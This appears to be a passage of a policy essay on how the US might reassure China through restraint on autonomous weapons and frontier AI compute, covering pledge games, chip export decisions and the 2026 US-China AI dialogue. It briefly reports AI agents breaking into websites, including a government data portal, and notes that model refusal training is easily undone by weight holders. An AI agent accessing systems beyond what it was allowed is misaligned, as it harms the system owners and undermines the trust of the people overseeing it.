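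The United States and Russia, though adversaries, opposed the same treaty. The reported American arguments concerned flexibility and civilian safety rather than Russian or Chinese intentions. Even a government that felt no threat could have made these arguments, while fear of stronger rivals might have led a government to support a treaty in the hope of restraining them.

Xinhua's report on the September talks is also weak evidence. China's state media had an obvious interest in making Washington look reckless, and the reporter wrote nothing about what Chinese officials feared. The United States has not taken a clear step of restraint for those officials to react to, since the directive still allowed the weapons and the declaration called for practices that the Pentagon already claimed to follow.

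No published experiment seems to have tested whether a promise to limit autonomous weapons makes a rival less afraid. The nearest studies deal with deterrence. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND describe a war game in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. They also suggest that replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones might make a country seem less committed, because it would risk fewer lives. If they are right, a state that keeps people in its ships and aircraft need not look weak. But one game with a handful of players cannot show how real governments would react, and keeping crews is different from promising to keep them.

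### Making a pledge cost something

In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner described four kinds of costly signal that could make governments' and companies' promises about AI more believable. A government can tie its hands with a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. It can spend money it cannot recover, for instance on large testing facilities. It can accept continuing costs, such as regular verification. Or it can invest in something that may later repay the expense, such as AI models whose workings are easier to understand.

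American policy since then has offered little encouragement for the first two methods. The order to rewrite Directive 3000.09 came less than three and a half years after the last revision, so a public commitment of that kind did not bind the government for long. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's office for operational testing by about half. But according to Small Wars Journal, NSPM-11 calls for standard ways of testing high-security AI systems, so the government has not given up on testing altogether.

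A state's spending on testing would reveal little about its aims, because an aggressive state also wants drones that hit the right target. Heavy investment in safety could persuade a rival that accidents are less likely, but it could also worry the rival, because reliable weapons are more useful in an attack. Regular verification is more promising, since a state planning to cheat would lose more from it than an honest one, but it risks exposing secrets to inspectors.

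A state would probably reassure a rival more by limiting machines that the rival can count. Large uncrewed submarines, for example, might one day follow a rival's missile submarines and threaten its ability to retaliate. Satellites can watch the docks and shipyards they need. A government that built only a few and kept them near its own coast could do less in a surprise attack, whatever software they carried. No nuclear-armed state has made such an offer in a form that would test this, so the argument rests on the earlier cases of tanks and missiles rather than on evidence about autonomous weapons.

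Whether a pledge made a country look weak would depend on the weapons the country kept. If the United States promised not to use autonomous weapons against people, it would still have its aircraft, missiles and piloted drones, and few rivals would think it had lost its resolve. It would give up more than it did when Nixon renounced biological weapons, though, because the Pentagon is creating a whole command for autonomous weapons.

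Ukraine would run a much greater risk. According to The Straits Times, drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties. People steer many of those drones, but Russian jamming gives Ukraine a strong reason to let software take over when the radio link fails. If Ukraine unilaterally renounced that software, Russian commanders could take advantage by jamming the drones, even if they did not think Ukraine had lost its resolve.

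## Offers of restraint on frontier compute

A rival can see the data centres where companies train the most capable AI models, though it cannot see what software a drone carries. These centres hold frontier compute, the large stocks of advanced chips that train and run the models. They take a long time to build and draw enormous amounts of power. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) doubt that the United States could secretly build superintelligence, an AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task, because China could look for signs of the project in energy use, supply chains and researchers' activity.

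The United States is ahead in advanced chips, so it has the most to offer. It could limit its own AI training, sell China better chips, open its data centres to inspectors, or promise not to use a decisive lead against anyone.

### What each offer would cost

A cap or pause on large training runs would slow the leader's own progress and cost its companies money. A rival could see whether new data centres were going up, but it would have trouble telling what the existing ones were doing, because the same chips can train a model one week and serve customers the next. A useful cap would have to limit the total computation in a run, because a limit on the number of chips used at once would only slow the run down. For example, a run that needs 9 million chip-days would take 18 days on 500,000 chips and 90 days on 100,000. The leader would also keep its chips during a pause and could start again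 within days, much as a state can return stored warheads to its missiles.

Loosening export controls raises the follower's capability without changing the leader's. The follower can count and test the chips it receives, and the leader cannot take them back. A leader that planned to dominate would therefore be more reluctant to sell its best chips than one that wanted only security. Selling older chips would reveal much less about the leader's intentions. The follower might also worry about depending on a supplier that could cut it off.

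Inspectors in data centres could learn far more than satellites can. To be fully reassured, a rival would have to know that the leader's known AI systems could not be used against it and that the leader had no secret ones. Checking for secret systems might mean tracking most of the advanced chips in the country. But inspectors might also learn how to build better models, or help their government steal one. Coe and Vaynman described this conflict between reassuring a rival and exposing secrets for weapons inspections in general.

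A leader that promised not to exploit a decisive lead could continue training models and keep its secrets. But it would give up nothing when it made the promise, and a rival could not tell whether the leader had kept its word until it was too late to respond.

### Why a rival might attack first

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest look for ways to make a promise of restraint believable. Some writers think that the first country with powerful AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could get its way indefinitely through every kind of power. It might invent new weapons, carry out devastating cyber-attacks, or find a way to stop a nuclear power from retaliating. Patell and Guest are far from sure that any of this is possible, but they worry that a government that believed it was possible might attack the leading country before it gained the advantage. Such a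 government might even risk nuclear war if it thought the alternative was "trampling", their term for the loss of a country's independence.

Patell and Guest define restraint as a decision not to threaten an adversary's survival even after gaining the power to do so. They answer the charge that this would be an undue concession by pointing out that a preventive war would be terrible for the United States too, even if it won. The United States would therefore have a selfish reason to reassure China or Russia.

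Good behaviour today may reveal little about how the United States would behave with far more power, a difficulty that Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A penalty that looks large now could also seem trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer. The people in charge may also leave office, or change their minds as domination comes within reach, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. China could therefore believe all of an American president's promises and still fear what a successor would do.

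### A pledge with a penalty

The appendix to *Demonstrating Restraint* contains several small games about these difficulties. In one, the leader makes a pledge and accepts a penalty, *m*, that applies only if it breaks the pledge. The follower then decides whether to attack. If it attacks, each side loses *c*. If it waits, the leader gains its decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. An aggressive leader would gain *D* from using it and a peaceful leader would gain nothing, while the follower would lose *B*. If the leader holds back, both sides get 0.

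Suppose *c* is 10, *D* is 50 and *B* is 100. With a penalty of 30, an aggressive leader would still make a net gain of 20 by breaking its pledge. Both kinds of leader would pledge in order to avoid being attacked, so the follower would learn nothing from the pledge. The follower would lose 10 by attacking, and 100 by waiting if the leader was aggressive. It would therefore wait only if it were at least 90 per cent sure that the leader was peaceful.

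With a penalty of 60, an aggressive leader would lose 10 by breaking the pledge, so it would hold back. The follower could then safely wait without knowing which kind of leader it faced. In Kydd's theory a concession reassures by revealing a state's aims, whereas the penalty does so by making even an aggressive leader keep the pledge. This works only if *m* is at least as large as *D*.

A pledge of this kind binds the leader only if breaking it carries a large enough penalty, and Patell and Guest doubt that public embarrassment could be enough. American voters might not mind a broken promise to China that brought enormous gains. Other countries usually punish a cheat by treating it worse later, but a country with a decisive advantage might not need their cooperation.

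In this game, a leader cannot show that it is peaceful by spending money in advance, which economists call a sunk cost. A peaceful leader would pay up to 10 to avoid an attack that would cost it 10. An aggressive leader would pay up to 60, because it would avoid the attack and also gain 50 afterwards. It will therefore pay any amount that a peaceful leader would. Instalment costs, which the leader must keep paying however it behaves, fail for the same reason.

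Reducible costs are more promising. The leader incurs them at the start and recovers them by keeping its word. For example, the United States might house a large number of AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. But an aggressive United States might be able to take the chips back by force, or might have become so rich that it no longer cared about losing them. To address the second problem, Patell and Guest suggest depositing things that AI would not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

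The game's result on sunk costs applies to spending on gestures, but less clearly to limits on compute. Wasting money hurts aggressive and non-aggressive leaders equally, but giving up the means of domination hurts an aggressive leader more, just as giving up tanks would have hurt an aggressive Soviet Union more than a non-aggressive one. The game doesn't include such a move because Patell and Guest set aside offers to avoid gaining a decisive advantage.

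They also calculate how the follower would respond to a peaceful leader that might turn aggressive. If the probability of this is *p*, the follower expects to lose *pB* by waiting and *c* by attacking, so it will wait only if *p* is no more than *c*/*B*. With the numbers above, that limit is 10 per cent. If each of the next two presidential elections had a 6 per cent chance of producing an aggressive leader, the combined chance would be nearly 12 per cent, which is over the limit, so the follower would attack.

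The pledge fails only if the new leader wants domination enough to accept the penalty of 60, an assumption Patell and Guest don't state. A leader who valued domination at 50 would still hold back. But it is easy to imagine a new leader valuing it highly enough if nobody knows beforehand how much a decisive advantage will be worth.

### Removing the option

A state could also try to remove its own ability to overpower others, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. For example, the United States might build AI systems that could not design the most threatening weapons, or that refused to design them no matter who asked.

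Nobody yet knows how to build AI models that reliably refuse to design weapons. Users often get models to do things that the developers tried to prevent, and anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. A model that would not design weapons could still make scientific discoveries that led to them. It could also help to build a successor that would design weapons, so the guarantee would have to hold for each new generation of models.

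Patell and Guest therefore propose a package of weaker measures. AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave. The president could appoint officials with records of restraint. Congress could require by law that it be consulted before any use of force, but the law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not cover an attack by AI systems that lasted an hour and involved no soldiers.

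Some of these measures could backfire. New rules for the Pentagon's most secret weapons programmes might reassure China that Congress was overseeing them, or convince it that the United States would soon have a capability worth concealing.

Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas involve building the limits into weapons. For example, a missile might disable itself on entering an adversary's airspace, or an American first strike might automatically cut the power to important military data centres. They think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such arrangements today, and far from obvious that it should.

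### When the rival is unsure

Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is very hard to demonstrate to a rival that is sure the United States both will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. But they think real governments will be much less certain, so modest measures might be enough to reassure them.

Suppose Chinese leaders in the game think there is a 60 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 40 per cent chance that it would then use it against China. The chance of disaster is the product of the three, 12 per cent, which is just above the 10 per cent at which an attack becomes worthwhile. An American gesture that lowered the last figure from 40 to 30 per cent would reduce the chance of disaster to 9 per cent. If Chinese leaders had been sure of the first two steps, the gesture would have had to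 lower the last figure to 10 per cent.

A more damaging war would also help. If attacking meant a loss of 30 for China instead of 10, it would tolerate a 30 per cent chance of disaster rather than attack. Nuclear weapons make the higher figure reasonable, since an attack on American data centres could lead to the destruction China was trying to avoid. A rival might also expect to catch up, in which case it would need the American promise to hold for only a few years.

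However, nobody in Washington can observe these probabilities, so a president could offer too little restraint and find out only when the adversary attacked.

### Not racing, or threatening to sabotage

Katzke and Futerman prefer that neither country build superintelligence. Advocates of an American race to build it assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions for the sake of argument, and argue that they make a race self-defeating. A rival that was losing would have good reason to attack. An AI able to defeat any army would be a catastrophe if its makers lost control of it, and haste would make a loss of control more likely. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of the AI would have power over everyone else in their own country.

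Katzke and Futerman conclude that the choice between racing and holding back resembles Jervis's Stag Hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the other country will hold back, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. A country should therefore hold back whenever *p* is above one ninth, which requires very little trust.

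The conclusion depends heavily on the low value they assign to winning alone. If winning alone were worth 9, *p* would have to be above one half. If it were worth more than 10, racing would always be better and the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma. Trump's officials speak of American leadership in AI as something to protect, so they presumably value winning at much more than 2.

Katzke and Futerman also think that each country could verify the other's restraint, because a superintelligence project would look different from civilian AI and be separate from the wider economy. This is doubtful if private companies build it in the data centres that serve their customers. Patell and Guest think the technology for checking AI systems is still immature.

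In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose deterrence instead. Each great power would be ready to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance, starting with methods such as cyber-attacks on its data centres, and this threat would discourage them all from trying. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later wrote that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja did not consider whether a state could deliberately build that trust.

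Deterrence by sabotage does not depend on trust in American intentions, but the United States would have to leave its data centres open to attack, a form of restraint that few governments would accept willingly. Each side must also be able to recognise a bid for dominance. If China mistook an ordinary commercial training run for one, it could start the conflict that the scheme is meant to prevent.

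Analysts disagree widely about how likely a preventive attack is. Patell and Guest put Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and Zachary Burdette and colleagues, who published *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* in 2025, at the low end. One of those colleagues, Karl Mueller, wrote with David Frelinger in February 2026 that the United States needs a "rideout" strategy for the transition to advanced AI. Two related essays appeared within the same three weeks, one by Michael Mazarr on stability and one by Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Patell and Guest cite all three as shorter treatments of restraint and related ideas by researchers at CSIS and RAND. Researchers at institutes that advise the American government are therefore discussing the idea, but all of this work is theoretical.

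### Nvidia's chips as a field test

American decisions on selling Nvidia's AI chips to China are the nearest thing to a real offer on compute. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay within earlier American limits, and in July it agreed to allow them again. In December Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip.

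Reassuring China was not an obvious aim of either decision. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, described the H20 as only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and said he wanted Chinese developers to keep relying on American technology. He also linked the July decision to a deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets, which would make it part of a bargain. The government arranged to take 15 per cent of the revenue from the H20 and later asked for 25 per cent from the H200. Pakistan Today's *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025) cites reports that Nvidia had lobbied the administration and Congress for the sales, and that lawmakers had left a limit on such sales out of a defence bill.

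China responded with suspicion. At the end of July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had hidden functions that could track the chip or switch it off. Nvidia said it did not. The regulator had some reason to ask, since members of Congress had proposed requiring exported chips to report their location. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20. But the Chinese government also wanted its companies to use Chinese chips, and a security scare was a convenient way to persuade them. The episode is therefore poor evidence of how much officials feared American chips.

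Patell and Guest suggest that controls built into hardware could one day limit what American AI systems can do and so reassure China. But in chips that China buys, the same technology would let the United States reverse its concession at any time.

The H200 did little better. Before Trump approved it, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he was not sure China would accept it. "We can't degrade chips that we sell to China," he said. Huang was arguing for permission to sell better chips, but he was right about demand. Nearly a year later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described "a paucity of orders", according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Bessent thought the Chinese were trying to build their own chip industry and were probably many years behind.

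Members of Congress from both parties objected that the sales would strengthen the Chinese armed forces and give away an American lead. If the argument from weakness were right, Beijing should have taken the sales as a sign that pressure worked and asked for more. American policy did move from the H20 to the H200 within five months, which is consistent with pressure having worked. But Nvidia had pressed for the change, and China did not hurry to buy the chips. In December 2025 Xin Qiang, an American studies specialist at Fudan University in Shanghai, attributed the American companies' efforts to fear of losing the Chinese market for good. His explanation concerns commercial motives and implies neither weakness nor goodwill by the American government.

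American chip sales to China are an imperfect test of reassurance because a government that sells chips for profit, and to keep its customers dependent, has given its rival no evidence of peaceful aims. If the rival doesn't relax, we can't infer how it would respond to a real sacrifice. Orders are also a bad measure of fear. Chinese companies might refuse American chips because they distrust the United States, because their government wants to support local manufacturers, or because they can rent better chips abroad.

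In November 2026 the United States restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. The curbs came days before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, The Straits Times reported in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told the paper that officials in Beijing blamed the curbs on divisions within the administration. If she is right, they did not see American chip policy as the work of a single government with settled aims, and they would have learned little about American intentions from one more licence for the H200.

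### When a company calls for a slowdown

Some leaders of American AI companies have asked for more caution than their government wants. On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people could lose control of superintelligence. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he wrote that researchers would have to leave the "default path" to avoid this. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for an urgent pause in developing advanced AI.

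Trump had ruled this out three days earlier. He told a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, his administration's preferred term for AI. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he also called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements that needed careful management. In September he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

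A company that pauses its training makes a sacrifice, but it cannot make an offer on behalf of its country. Suppose an American laboratory is two months ahead of its nearest American competitor and eight months ahead of the best Chinese one. If it stops for six months and the others carry on, the American competitor takes the lead and the gap with China shrinks only from eight months to six. To close the gap, the government would have to hold back every American laboratory.

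Companies also pause for different reasons. A laboratory that stops because it cannot control its models is trying to make them safe and reliable, which an aggressive government would want too. The laboratory's pause does not bind the armed forces, which could still use the models it has already built. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

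Chinese observers may not distinguish between companies and the state in this way. According to research by W. Xiao that Patell and Guest cite, Chinese military researchers consistently treated Google DeepMind's abilities as part of American state power when its program beat the best human players at the board game Go. Analysts who think this way might have taken an American executive's call for a slowdown as a hint of official policy. When the president then contradicted it, they might have concluded that the call was a trick or that the executive had no influence.

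Xi's public remarks are more about access to AI than the speed of its development. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he said that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country" and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". A government with that complaint would have little reason to welcome a slowdown that left American companies ahead, and might object to it much as Moscow objected to the Baruch Plan. This is an inference from Xi's general remarks about AI, which do not show how Chinese officials read the warnings from American laboratories. Public speeches would be a weak guide to that anyway.

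### The dialogue of 2026

In September 2026 American and Chinese officials discussed AI during a round of trade negotiations in the United States. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the talks. Later that month Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence".

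The channel is negotiated, so it is not unilateral reassurance, but it could remove the fear that an accidental intrusion was a deliberate attack. OpenAI had admitted earlier in the year that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks online by themselves, had broken into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche pointed out that if such agents got into sensitive Chinese systems, it is unclear how Washington would convince Beijing that the intrusion was not deliberate. A warning through an agreed channel might help, though a government planning an attack could send the same warning. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks how the two sides will define an incident and who will answer at each end.

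On 10 November Bessent said the two countries also expected to share methods of testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports his warning that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Sharing test methods, a much smaller step than opening a data centre, would let each side learn how the other judges danger without seeing its models.

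Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. This goes further than the 2024 statement in Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, and neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) says that China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control".

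The understanding might still require some sacrifice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, says the Chinese armed forces have tried to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries. They would give up part of that advantage if they had to wait for a person to approve each major action. Until the two governments say which actions count as major, neither can tell how much the other has agreed to give up.

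Patell and Guest see regular talks mainly as a supplement to costlier signals. They think talks could let American officials find out whether their promises were working before it was too late, which a president in Patell and Guest's game would not know. Talks that continued across administrations could also provide some evidence that American aims had not changed. Trump's assurance in Shenzhen covered only his time in office. With about two years of his presidency left, he told Xi that they would "never have a problem" while both were in charge, according to The Straits Times.

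The next session of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but it is unclear whether it took place. Bessent's speech of 10 November was not a session of the dialogue, although Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) could give that impression. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought Trump felt free to approve the talks because he was confident that the United States was ahead. Chan considered an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".
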